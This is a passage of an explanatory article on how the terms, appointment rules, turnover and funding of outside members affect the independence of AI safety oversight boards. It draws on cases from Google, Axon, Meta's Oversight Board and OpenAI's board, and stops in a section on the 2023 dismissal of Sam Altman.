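# Terms, turnover and independence of outside members on AI safety oversight boards

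## How terms and appointment rules shape an overseer's independence

Some AI companies and governments ask outsiders to judge whether advanced AI systems are safe to develop and release. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a Safety and Security Committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no financial stake in the company. Much older bodies in other fields do comparable work, with outsiders helping to set interest rates, review new drugs, inspect nuclear safety and check company accounts.

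An outside member of an AI safety oversight board is neither an employee nor an executive of the organisation the board oversees. Rules determine how long these members serve, whether they can serve again, who appoints them and who can dismiss them. These rules matter because they can affect the risk of capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of the organisation it oversees, or of whoever appoints it.

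### What outside members do

A board member mostly reads the company's account of what a new model can do and what could go wrong, asks about the gaps, and gives a view. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) write that a board might also flag hazards that a risk assessment left out, commission an outside audit, or hear from whistleblowers. They point out that many company directors work part-time and rely on what management tells them. An ethics board of outsiders is in an even weaker position, because it has only public information and whatever the company decides to share.

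The effect of a member's objection depends on the board's powers. Some boards can only advise, so leadership may go ahead despite the objection. Others can veto or delay the release of a model. A few can choose company directors, as Anthropic's trustees do. This power works slowly, but it lets trustees who never examine a model replace the people who make decisions about it.

A board's ability to enforce its powers also depends on their legal form. Schuett and colleagues explain that if a company contracts to obey its ethics board and then refuses, it would typically owe compensation, but the board could not force it to comply. A board can usually enforce rights that the company has written into its charter or attached to a special class of shares.

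A company also has more reason to care who sits on a board when the board has power. It can tolerate a hostile member who only advises, but it has far more to gain from a friendly one when that member's vote could stop a launch.

### The five rules

A term is the fixed period for which a member is appointed. Tenure is the time she actually serves, which may be shorter or longer than one term. Bodies differ in how long terms last and whether they are renewable (the same member may serve another). Some bodies stagger terms so that they end in different years and only part of the body changes at a time. The overseen company, an outside authority, or the sitting members may appoint new members. When sitting members choose their own successors, this is called self-selection. Bodies also differ in who can remove a member and on what grounds.

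Many writers on oversight treat American regulatory commissions as a model for combining these rules. Congressional Digest's *Presidential Firing Power* (2026) traces the design back nearly 140 years and lists its usual features as staggered terms, seats divided between the two parties, and limits on early dismissal by the president. Those limits allow removal only for cause, commonly defined as "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office," according to the Constitutional Accountability Center, an advocacy group. The Partnership for Public Service's *Dismantling Independence* counts 33 full-time boards and commissions with some mixture of such features. Their purposes included putting expertise first, keeping policy steady between administrations, and limiting any single president's influence.

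Part of the arrangement was custom. According to the Partnership for Public Service, presidents of both parties historically replaced members gradually, as terms expired, and often renominated incumbents. The Partnership now says that both these norms and the law are eroding.

People can also expect too much from legal independence. Devins and Lewis (2023), in *The Independent Agency Myth*, surveyed department heads and supervisors in executive and independent agencies in 2014 and 2020. They conclude that defenders of the independent agencies wrongly assume these agencies have the expertise and influence claimed for them. A board member who cannot be fired may still lack the knowledge to raise sound objections or the standing to have them taken seriously.

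### Routes to capture

Board members can be captured without being bribed, perhaps most familiarly through reappointment. Suppose a member wants another term and knows who will decide whether she gets one. She expects that person to remember a dissent (a recorded vote or statement against the majority's decision), so she softens her objection or raises it only in private.

The hope of a later job works in much the same way, except that the reward is a post outside the board, perhaps at the company, at one of its investors or in government. This can happen without any promise, as long as the member believes that future employers prefer people who did not make trouble.

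The overseen company can influence members during their terms through pay and access to information. A company that pays members' fees can threaten to stop, and one that controls the documents can send them late or bury the important page in a very long file. Schuett and colleagues discuss both dangers and prefer indirect funding, along with several sources of information that members can check against one another.

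Familiarity weakens an outside member's independence slowly. She meets the same executives month after month, comes to trust them, and starts to share their idea of an ordinary risk. She gives them the benefit of the doubt on a question she would have pressed in her first year. This can happen even if she wants nothing from them. The effect should grow with tenure, which is why researchers on company boards have studied long-serving directors so closely.

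The choice of members also shapes a board's independence before its first meeting. An appointer who picks people who already agree with him has no need to threaten them later. These members may vote sincerely, and protecting them from dismissal also keeps the views he chose them for on the board.

A long, secure term makes board members less dependent on whoever decides their reappointment. But it also gives them more time to become close to the people they oversee, and it prolongs the effects of a biased selection process.

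### The price of dissent

The prospect of reappointment can discourage a board member from dissenting. Suppose she values another term at R, counting the pay, the status and the chance to do useful work, and thinks that dissenting would raise her chance of losing that term by p. Her expected loss from dissenting is then pR, so she needs a reason to dissent that is worth more to her than that. If she values the term at $100,000 and puts p at 0.2, the reason has to be worth more than $20,000. It might be conscience, professional reputation or the harm she hopes to prevent.

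The probability p is the member's own belief, so members who suspect that an appointer would punish dissent may stay silent even if the appointer never would. Generous pay raises R, so the salary needed to attract good candidates to a renewable seat also gives members more to lose by dissenting.

A non-renewable term removes this cost, since the member has no further term to lose, but it doesn't protect her chances of getting her next job. If that job is worth J and dissent lowers the chance of getting it by q, a cost of qJ remains. This cost may matter even more to a member who knows the date on which she must leave. A non-renewable term also doesn't help much if the appointer can dismiss her at will, because she could still lose the rest of her current term.

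The European Court of Human Rights offers unusually good evidence on how reappointment affects independence. The court has one judge for each member state, and that judge automatically sits on cases involving the state that nominated her. Earlier studies of judges usually could not separate two explanations for favouritism, that judges favour their governments in order to keep the job or that governments choose judges who agree with them. *(Non)Renewable Terms and Judicial Independence in the European Court of Human Rights* (Stiansen, 2022) separated them by using a 2010 reform that ended reappointment. The reform significantly reduced judges' tendency to favour the states that had nominated them, which shows that some of the favouritism came from the incentive to seek reappointment.

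Molbæk-Steensig reports in *Judicial independence and impartiality* that judges wrote more opinions after the change. More of these criticised the appointing state and fewer defended it.

*Shaping the Bench*, a study of reappointments to the Court of Justice of the European Union, reports that governments consider a judge's ideology when deciding whether to keep her, and that secret voting does not protect her. Reappointment is still common, because governments also want judges who have influence inside the court. The study presents this as a challenge to the belief that renewable terms weaken independence.

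That conclusion seems too strong. The study examines which judges governments reappoint, and governments would also reappoint most judges if the judges had already adjusted their behaviour to stay acceptable. Stiansen's comparison is more direct evidence of how judges behave. Still, both courts consist of professional judges whom governments nominate, and a part-time adviser to a technology company may care much less about a second term.

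Ending reappointment also does not change how members are first chosen. Voeten, in *The Politics of International Judicial Appointments*, used dissents at the human rights court to place its judges on a scale from activism to restraint. Differences between the judges' legal cultures did not explain where they fell on it. Governments may therefore still look for the kind of judge they want, whether or not judges can serve a second term.

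### How fast an appointer can replace a majority

Staggered terms limit how quickly an appointer can fill a board. With N seats and evenly staggered terms of T years, N/T seats open each year, so a board of nine with nine-year terms has one opening a year. An appointer who begins with no allies on that board needs five years to reach a majority of five, so one who holds office for only four years does not reach it.

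Long terms protect a board's independence only if members serve them out. If members of a nine-seat board with nine-year terms leave after 4.5 years on average, two seats open each year, and the appointer can fill a majority in two and a half years. As a rule of thumb, replacing a majority takes a little over half the average tenure. Turnover, the share of seats that change hands in a year, is therefore a better measure of a board's protection than the term in its charter.

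Short tenure has the opposite drawback: the board loses expertise and memory. New members have to learn how the company works and what it promised last time. Suppose, for illustration, that this takes two years. The table shows the effect on a nine-seat board if every member serves the same length of time and departures are evenly spaced.

| Years each member serves | Seats opening per year | Years until an appointer has five seats | Members with at least two years' service |
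|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| 4.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | about 1.7 | 3 |
| 1 | 9 | about 0.6 | 0 |

Over this range, longer service gives the board more experience and more protection from a sudden takeover. But members also grow more familiar with the company they oversee, and a bad appointment lasts longer. Renewable terms are one way to avoid these problems, since an appointer can keep the good members and drop the weak ones, but they bring back the loss pR.

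The table assumes that members leave at a steady rate. If several resign together in protest, the appointer may fill a majority of seats at once. An appointer who inherits two reliable allies needs only three more seats, which takes three years on the nine-year schedule if the allies' own terms do not end first. Staggered terms offer little protection if the appointer can dismiss members without cause, because the appointer need not wait for any term to end.

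When a board appoints its own members, no outsider can take control of it by waiting for vacancies, but the sitting majority can keep choosing like-minded successors indefinitely.

### Groupthink

Members also influence each other, which creates a risk of groupthink. The psychologist Irving Janis, who proposed a theory of it in 1971, defined it in *Groupthink* as the thinking of people in a close group whose search for agreement overrides their realistic appraisal of the alternatives. The term is now commonly used more loosely for any agreement that comes from a wish to conform or a shared background rather than from each member's own judgement of the evidence.

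Janis worked from the records of American foreign policy disasters, above all the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961. Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, objected strongly in a memorandum but then said very little in the meetings. At the most important meeting, Kennedy asked the others in turn for their votes but did not call on Schlesinger. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, took Schlesinger aside and told him not to push any further. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, did not pass on the objections of three officials outside the group.

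Janis drew eight symptoms of groupthink from such cases, including self-censorship, an illusion of unanimity, and "mindguards", members who shield the leader from unwelcome information. He thought the danger grew with the group's friendliness and team spirit.

Groupthink is a persuasive story, but as a theory it has weak empirical support. In *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, Turner and Pratkanis (1998) counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies. The full pattern rarely appeared in case studies or experiments. Groups did discuss less when their leaders told them to limit discussion, but few experiments found the poor decisions that were supposed to follow. No research had confirmed the full causal chain, in which a group's circumstances produce the symptoms of groupthink and those symptoms lead to poor decisions.

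Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, also found that research on groupthink had lagged far behind the idea's popularity. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, describes a 2000 experiment in which Won-Woo Park tested 23 of the theory's predictions. Two received significant support, while seven relationships ran significantly in the opposite direction. Aldag also cites research in which closer groups showed more dissent and less self-censorship, roughly the reverse of what Janis expected.

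Part of Janis's groupthink model holds up, but the idea is older than Janis. Solomon Asch's experiments had already shown that people will go along with a group against plain facts, and in 1932 Richard Schanck described how each doubter in a group may stay silent because he believes he is the only one. Aldag accepts the use of "groupthink" for this sort of excessive agreement, as long as people don't treat it as proof of the whole model. The evidence gives little reason to break up a board merely because its members get on well.

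### How many opinions a board really has

Board members who trained in the same places, worked at the same companies and read the same briefing will tend to make the same mistakes, even without any pressure to conform.

Suppose that each of n members estimates a risk with an error of variance σ², and that the errors of any two members have correlation r. The average of their estimates then has an error variance of σ²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n, as Fernandes (2024), in *Combining Combined Forecasts*, sets out. A board of m members with fully independent errors would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent members to which the real board is equivalent:

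m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For nine members, m is 9/3.4, or about 2.6, when r = 0.3, and 9/1.8, or 5, when r = 0.1. As n grows, m approaches but never exceeds 1/r, which is about 3.3 when r = 0.3. At that r, doubling the board from nine to eighteen members adds only about a third of an opinion. Clemen and Winkler (1985) reached the general result in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and called the upper bounds "remarkably low".

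The same formula applies to how sharply a committee's vote share concentrates, but voting also requires distinguishing shared noise from shared error, as *Odds Law* (2026) does. If common influences never make members worse than chance, the majority of a large enough committee will still be right, though accuracy improves more slowly as members are added. If some situations mislead most of the committee at once, adding more members of the same kind won't correct the vote in those cases. This could happen when the company gives every member the same misleading briefing.

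It is easiest to measure r where the right answers are known. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine AI models as judges of how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 human annotators. Although the models came from seven families, their errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas 99.99% would be expected if their errors were independent.

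These judges were machines, so the figure should not be applied to people. For a human safety board, r is very hard to estimate because the board decides few cases and may never learn whether it was right. The values of 0.3 and 0.1 are illustrations.

Discussion also changes the count. In Fernandes's model, experts hear some of their colleagues' forecasts and revise their own before reporting. If everyone hears from the same number of colleagues, the average forecast is no worse than it would be without discussion. The worst sparse arrangement is a star, in which everyone talks only to one central person.

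In the model, a central chair on a board of nine equally good members with independent errors gets about 46% of the weight in the final average, compared with an equal share of 11%. The board's average is then about as accurate as an equally weighted average of four members' opinions. The model leaves out anything useful that members learn from argument, but it shows why it can help to collect their views before the chair speaks.

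The value of turnover depends on where the appointer looks for successors. A board could replace all nine members every three years and keep the same r if each newcomer came from the same circle as the person who left. Self-selection is a particular worry because people tend to know, and rate highly, others who think as they do.

### What the literature on AI boards recommends

Schuett and colleagues give the fullest account of how to design an AI ethics board. They suggest that a special formation committee will often be the best way to choose the first members, since a poor initial choice can cause the board to fail. They think the board is more independent if it chooses later members itself, because otherwise the company could steer it over time.

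In their view, removing a member should require both a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct, and a substantive decision that the company disliked should never count as such a reason. They also recommend a mix of technical, ethical and legal expertise, and diversity of background. They note that a charter can limit terms, but don't argue for a particular length.

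Letting the board choose its own members, as advised, keeps the company from filling vacancies, but it also leaves sitting members free to choose people like themselves. The call for diversity helps only if someone holds the board to it.

In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, an essay for the legal site Lawfare that starts from the American commissions, Caputo (2024) argues that an independent board is not enough if the teams that supply its information answer to the chief executive. His example is OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviewed warnings about dangerous capabilities. As Caputo described it in October 2024, the chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board, and they had no stated protection from removal. Membership rotated every year, which left little room for institutional memory. To check the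 chief executive, the directors thus relied on facts from a group whose membership he controlled.

As a remedy, Caputo proposes that the board ratify appointments, that members be protected from removal, and that the company set aside money for safety work that does not depend on its continued growth. He accepts that this would slow decisions and use resources that could go elsewhere. He also concedes that American law has been moving against independent agencies since *Seila Law v. CFPB*, the Supreme Court case on the president's power to dismiss the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

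Hardly any of this advice has been tested. Schuett and colleagues reason from a small number of existing boards, some of which collapsed, and call the subject understudied. Neither they nor Caputo compare AI boards with different terms to see which dissented more or caught more problems, and such a comparison would be difficult because so few boards exist.

The analogy with public agencies is also imperfect, because a company can usually rewrite an internal policy that protects its overseers. Congress writes a commissioner's protections into statute, and the president cannot repeal them alone. Caputo thinks some external regulation would still be necessary, even in a company that adopted everything he proposes.

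## Company ethics boards: Google, Axon and Meta's Oversight Board

Google closed its AI ethics council in 2019, nine days after announcing it. In 2022, most members of the ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and body cameras for police, resigned over a plan for armed drones. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on posts on Facebook and Instagram, has operated since 2020. All three companies designed their own oversight bodies, but Meta gave a separate trust its board members' contracts and the money to pay them.

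### Google's council

On 26 March 2019, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) named eight people to advise Google on problems such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Google had invited all eight, who included a behavioural economist, a philosopher and a former American deputy secretary of state. They would serve for the rest of 2019 and meet four times, and Google planned to publish a report on their discussions. Walker, the company's president of global affairs, mentioned no power to stop or delay a project.

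Two of the appointments drew protest almost at once. One was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Kowitt (2019), in *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council*, reported that a group of employees published an open letter on 1 April calling for her removal. They described her views as "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant". Nearly 2,500 employees and more than 300 outsiders signed the petition, according to Common Dreams (2019).

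The other disputed member was Dyan Gibbens, who ran a company that develops autonomous systems for the defence industry. MIT Technology Review pointed out that thousands of Google employees had already protested against their company's work on drone imaging for the US Air Force. The privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti turned down his seat.

Google ended the council on 4 April. It had never met, as AIwire's *Ethical Dispute Ends Google’s AI Ethics Panel* (2019) noted. In an update to Walker's post, the company said that the council could not work as intended "in the current environment" and that it would find other ways to get outside opinions.

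The petitioners had asked Google to remove one member, James, but the announcement had set out no procedure for doing so. Google avoided deciding whether to keep her by dismissing the whole board. Keeping her would have meant defending a choice that thousands of its staff had rejected, while removing her would have shown the other members that they held their seats only as long as the company found them convenient.

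An outside committee might have helped by choosing the first members, because Google could then have pointed to somebody else's reasons for the appointments. That is only a guess, and many of the people who objected to James would probably have objected whoever chose her. Google could also end the council with little consequence beyond some bad publicity, because the members had less than a year to serve and no power over Google's products. Because they never met, nobody can know whether they would have disagreed with Google.

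### Axon's armed drones

Axon's board could only advise, but for several years its advice seemed to influence the company. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the nine members who left pointed to Axon's decisions to keep facial recognition out of its products and to withdraw a tool for collecting social media data. They had also valued learning early what a police supplier was considering building, because they could then warn legislators and the public.

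In spring 2022 Axon's ethics board considered a small trial of Taser-equipped drones for situations in which a police officer might otherwise fire a gun, and voted 8–4 against it. The members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls a responsible trial would need and began work on a public report.

On 2 June, soon after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Axon announced a far larger plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places, where AI-powered surveillance would activate them. Barry Friedman, the law professor who had chaired the board, told The Markup (2023) that he had "begged" Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, not to go public without consulting the board, as its operating principles required. MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) describes an interview in which Smith defended the idea, saying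 that the drone could save lives and should be part of the public debate on school safety.

Nine members announced their resignations on 6 June, and Axon halted the project. The board had 12 members before the resignations according to The Markup, and 13 according to Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022). Only eight people had voted against the small trial, so at least one of the nine who resigned had supported it or not voted.

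The members resigned because Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult them and had proposed the kind of constant surveillance they had opposed for years. They acknowledged that the company had rejected their advice before, and they could accept being overruled.

### What resignation can do

Axon announced a larger plan despite the members' vote, but halted it within four days, as members resigned. The resignations may not have been the only reason, because many other people had also objected. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thanked both the board and everyone who had complained on social media (EFF, 2022).

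A resignation is persuasive partly because the member gives up the rest of her term, which gives outsiders good reason to believe that she means her objection. When nine members resign together and publish a joint statement, the company also cannot easily present the dispute as one person's quarrel.

But members can resign only once. EFF, whose litigation director was among the nine who left, described the drone plan as thwarted "for now", and The Markup later reported that Axon had bought a maker of military drones. The nine could no longer question that purchase from inside the company, and they had given up the early view of its products that they valued. Three or four members of the old board remained, and Axon faced far less internal opposition to its later decisions.

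Resignations also remove the company's strongest critics first, because the members most troubled by a decision are the most likely to leave. If the company appoints their successors, it can look for people who will be easier to work with. Threatening to resign may therefore be more useful than resigning, as long as the company believes the threat. It will eventually stop believing members who repeatedly threaten to leave but never do.

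How much members give up by resigning depends on their powers. Axon's advisers, like the members who have resigned from NASA's safety panel, had no binding vote, so they lost access and a chance to persuade. The directors who left OpenAI's board in 2023 gave up formal power over the company, which passed to the people who stayed or replaced them. A member who can block a decision therefore has more reason to stay and use that power.

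### How members of Meta's board get and keep their seats

Users of Facebook and Instagram can appeal to the Oversight Board when they disagree with Meta's decision to remove a post or leave it up. Meta must carry out the board's ruling on that post unless doing so could break the law. Meta must also consider the board's broader policy recommendations and respond to them publicly, but it can reject them.

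Oversight Board members don't work for Meta. Meta funds a trust, which owns a separate company that contracts with the members and pays them. Under the charter (Oversight Board, 2023), members can serve up to three three-year terms. The current bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025) accordingly cap total service at nine years and limit co-chairs to two three-year terms in that role.

Public consultation in 2019 shaped some of these rules. Facebook, as Meta was then called, agreed in *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019) that it should not name the whole board alone. Some people worried that the company could dismiss members, but Facebook confirmed in *Capturing Feedback* (2019) that the trust would hold that power instead. The table shows how the charter and bylaws divide the main decisions.

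| Decision | Who makes it | Meta's part |
|---|---|---|
| First co-chairs | Meta | Chose them |
| Other founding members | Meta and the co-chairs; trustees formally appointed them | Chose them jointly |
| New members now | The board votes; trustees appoint or reject | May propose candidates |
| Another term | Trustees approve members who have fulfilled their contracts | None |
| Dismissal | Trustees, for breaches of the code of conduct | None |
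| Choice of trustees | Meta | Chooses them |
| Further funding | Meta | Decides the amount |

Renewal is nearly automatic. A committee of the board lists the eligible members who want to continue, and the trustees approve all those who have done the work their contracts require. A member therefore has little reason to fear losing her next term for ruling against Meta. In practice, the seat works much like a single nine-year term with two natural points to leave.

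Members' protection against dismissal is harder to assess. The charter forbids the trustees from removing members for their decisions on content, but the trustees judge whether a member has broken the code of conduct, and they can also amend the code. Meta must agree to changes in certain parts, including the rules on conflicts of interest. The trustees, whom Meta chose, therefore control the only ground for dismissal. They could not simply make disagreement with Meta an offence, because the code may not contradict the charter. Changing the charter requires the agreement of Meta, a majority of the individual trustees and a majority of the board.

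Much therefore depends on who the trustees are. The Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed* lists six, including a former judge of South Africa's Constitutional Court and a former dean of Yale Law School. People with careers like these probably don't need Meta's approval, but the charter and bylaws don't require Meta to choose people of the same standing next time.

The board also protects members by hiding how they vote. Panels of five decide standard cases, and staff assign members to them at random where possible. The board publishes dissenting views but doesn't name the panellists. This anonymity makes it harder for Meta, a government or an angry user to punish individual members, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking whether members dissent less the longer they serve.

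### Turnover since 2020

The Oversight Board began with four co-chairs and 16 other members, whom Facebook introduced in May 2020. The company expected to appoint 20 more, according to AList (2020). The board grew more slowly than expected, reaching 23 members when three joined in May 2022, according to its own announcement. Writing for Meta, Harris (2022) said in *Introducing New Members of the Oversight Board* that the company and the board had selected these three together.

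The Oversight Board's first large round of renewals came in 2023, when 17 of the members appointed in 2020 began second terms on 1 April (Oversight Board, 2023). Three of the four original co-chairs were among them. The fourth, Jamal Greene, had left in January, and Maina Kiai was stepping down to work on other projects. The board did not name anyone who had wanted another term but not received one.

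Meta played no part in these renewals. It also stopped taking part in choosing new members once the board had filled two seats for which the search was already under way. The board also dropped the target of 40 members because it had concluded, after three years of work, that 26 was the best number for timely decisions.

Seventeen of the 20 original members were renewed, so about 5% of the founding seats emptied each year during the first three years. If every member had left after one term, the figure would have been about 33%. The board kept most of its early experience, and nearly everyone Meta had helped to choose stayed on after Meta gave up its role in selection. Members the company appointed in 2020 could serve until 2029.

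The charter calls for staggered appointments, but all 17 founding members who were renewed began their second terms on the same day. Any of them who serve the full nine years will therefore reach the limit together, around spring 2029. Sitting members now select new ones, so these departures would not give Meta control of the board. However, the board could lose much of its institutional memory at once, unless some founding members leave earlier.

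In April 2026 the Oversight Board announced that Evelyn Aswad, a founding member who had been a co-chair for three years, was leaving for personal reasons. Helle Thorning-Schmidt and Michael McConnell finished their time as co-chairs but stayed on as ordinary members for third and final terms. The A.V. Club's *Meta's Oversight Board sounds pretty blindsided by Zuckerberg's fact-check ending decree* reported that the board had 21 members in April 2025, five fewer than the number it had called optimal.

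Since 2023 the board has chosen its own members, though the bylaws require it to have members from seven regions of the world. The trustees can reject a candidate but cannot appoint someone the board has not approved.

### How Meta funds the board

Meta first committed $130 million to the Oversight Board, which it estimated would cover about six years, or two full terms (Facebook, *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board*, 2019). It later pledged another $150 million. According to the board, Meta cannot take back money it has put into the trust, and the trustees can spend it only on the board's work. In 2024 Meta committed at least $30 million a year for three more years.

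The arrangement looked much less secure by April 2026. According to unnamed sources in Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*, the company had told members it might stop paying after 2028. It had already cut the board's funding significantly that year and signalled further cuts in 2027 and 2028. Staff expected another round of layoffs. The sources also said Meta was referring fewer cases and policy questions to the board.

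In May the board announced new funding to keep it running through 2028. Carozza, in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, thanked Meta and wrote that the company would keep referring difficult cases. Reuters put the amount at $13 million, less than half the annual funding Meta had promised in 2024. Tolomia (2026), in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*, reported that Meta had yet to transfer part of the money for 2028.

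Because the trust is irrevocable, Meta cannot punish the board by taking back money already paid in, but it can decline to pay more. A founding member who serves until the nine-year limit in 2029 would still be on the board after its announced funding ends.

### Can a board that Meta pays be independent?

Critics questioned the board's financial independence before it had heard a case. Just Security's *Facebook Bylaws for Takedown Oversight Board*, an analysis of the first bylaws, argued that Facebook kept financial control through the trust despite its large initial grant. Meta chooses the trustees, who approve the annual budget and must ask the company for more money when funds run low. Under the bylaws, Meta also uses the trust's reports on the board's performance to decide on future funding.

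The criticism sharpened in January 2025, when Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on topics such as immigration and gender identity without consulting the board. The Global Coalition for Tech Justice, a group of more than 250 civil society organisations and other campaigners, called on the board's members to resign together. In a letter quoted in Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest*, the coalition argued that the board had "no real power" and helped to conceal Meta's conduct.

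The co-chairs chose to stay. They replied that the board was examining the changes and would issue binding decisions and recommendations that Meta would have to answer. In April the board publicly accused Meta of acting "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure" and urged the company to assess the possible harm, as Reuters' *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reported.

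The board's defenders can also cite its wider record. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026) count more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. In Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, Turner (2026) reports that the company had responded to 326 recommendations.

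These totals are weak evidence of how much the board has influenced Meta. A response may be a refusal, and partial adoption can mean many different things. A company could also accept many small recommendations while ignoring the few that would lose it money or political favour. The published decisions are better evidence because outsiders can read the board's reasons and see what it asked Meta to do.

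Meta's money does not make independent judgement impossible for the Oversight Board's members. They criticised one of the most important policy changes Meta had made since creating the board, and they kept their seats. But they could only urge Meta to reconsider the policy, so critics were right that Meta could decide the largest question without them. The board kept binding power over individual posts.

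The board's rules prevent Meta from dismissing a member for an unwelcome decision, but they don't prevent it from cutting the whole board's budget or sending it less work. Platformer attributed the cuts to cost pressures and changing priorities, and neither Platformer nor Reuters, which reported on the new funding, described them as a punishment. Even so, members may become more cautious if they suspect that another public rebuke of Meta would put their colleagues' and staff's jobs at risk.

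Unlike Axon's advisers, the members who stayed at Meta kept a valuable formal power, since they could still overturn decisions about particular posts and publish criticism in an official decision. By staying, they may also have made Meta look more accountable than it was. How to weigh these effects depends partly on whether the rulings on posts matter more than the policies behind them, and the board's critics and members evidently disagree about that.

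### What its members propose for AI companies

The Oversight Board reviews content on social media. It doesn't test new AI models for dangerous abilities or decide whether a company may release them, so its record offers evidence about appointments, funding and public explanations of decisions, but not about whether outsiders can judge the safety of an advanced AI system.

Several members nevertheless began recommending parts of their model to AI companies in 2026. Yoshino and Lemos want bodies that make specific decisions and publish their reasons. Under their proposal, members would come from around the world, serve fixed, staggered terms and be removable only for cause. The company could not take back the body's funding. The body would control its own membership and clearly separate its binding decisions from its advice, and the company would have to respond publicly to both.

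Yoshino and Lemos also want the overseers to judge companies by standards that the companies can't change at will. The Oversight Board relies on international human rights law as well as Meta's own policies. For an AI company, Yoshino and Lemos suggest that a charter or constitution could serve as such a standard if the company had committed to it in advance.

In September another member published *Tying Tech to the Mast* (Nossel, 2026), which draws on her experience at Meta to discuss what oversight of frontier AI would require. On 1 October the board addressed an open letter to the people building AI, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (Oversight Board, 2026).

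These writers know the model from experience, but they also have an interest in its success. Their board's future after 2028 is uncertain, and Platformer described one option in which the trust would create a new body to work for other technology companies. Yoshino and Lemos admit that the board is "far from perfect".

Their proposals also go further than Meta's arrangement in some respects. The board's charter provides for staggered terms, yet most of its founding members renewed on the same day. Irrevocable funding has protected the money already paid but has not assured the board of more. An AI company that copied the wording of Meta's documents could reproduce both problems.

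Speed is another difficulty. The Oversight Board normally has up to 90 days to select a case, and it aims to decide within another 90. It can move faster in urgent cases, and Meta can restore a post it wrongly removed. But a company that releases a model's underlying files cannot get them back from everyone who has downloaded them, so an overseer would have to decide before the release.

The board has said it will share its lessons with AI developers, and it would like to work with them directly. According to Tolomia, that would require changing the board's legal documents, and Meta had not moved forward with the idea by late May 2026.

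## OpenAI's board and its Safety and Security Committee

The outsiders who oversee safety at OpenAI are directors of the nonprofit that controls it, now called the OpenAI Foundation. Formally, they have more power than members of the Google, Axon or Meta boards. In November 2023 the outside directors and a colleague dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days he had returned and most of the directors who dismissed him had left the board.

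OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024. The committee can stop the release of a model, but OpenAI has published little about how long its members serve, who can remove them or what the committee has decided.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit and later added a business, which the nonprofit's board controlled. Investors in the business had no vote on who sat on that board.

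The board had nine members at the start of 2023. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist, and Shivon Zilis, an executive at Elon Musk's company Neuralink, left in March. Will Hurd, a former congressman, left that summer to run for president. All three seats were still empty in November.

Three of the six remaining directors worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

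On 17 November Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman. The board accused him of not being "consistently candid" with it (Fan and Nguyen, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, 2025). It also removed Brockman, who was not at the meeting, as chair, and he resigned as president the same day.

People still dispute the directors' full reasons for removing Altman. One source at the time said Altman and Brockman, who favoured commercial products, had clashed with directors who put the nonprofit's mission first. Courthouse News reported from the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman that former directors said they had raised concerns about OpenAI's safety processes.

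Investors and employees began pressing for Altman's return within a day. On 20 November Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new laboratory there. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned.

Altman and Brockman returned to OpenAI on 22 November under a deal that did not restore their board seats. The new board consisted of former Twitter chair Bret Taylor, former US treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. Altman was a director again by May 2024.

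Nobody outside the board had a legal right to remove these directors, so longer terms or a rule of removal for cause would not have protected them. The employees and Microsoft could instead threaten to leave them in charge of a company with almost no staff. The employees' threat to resign was far more powerful than the resignations Axon's overseers used to put pressure on their company, because OpenAI's board could not have replaced the employees.

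### How empty seats changed the majority

The four directors who dismissed Altman would not have had a majority at the start of the year. The table shows how many votes a majority of the whole board required as directors left.

| Time in 2023 | Directors in office | Votes needed | Could these four dismiss Altman alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 9 | 5 | No |
| After one departure in March | 8 | 5 | No |
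| After both departures in March | 7 | 4 | Yes |
| November | 6 | 4 | Yes |

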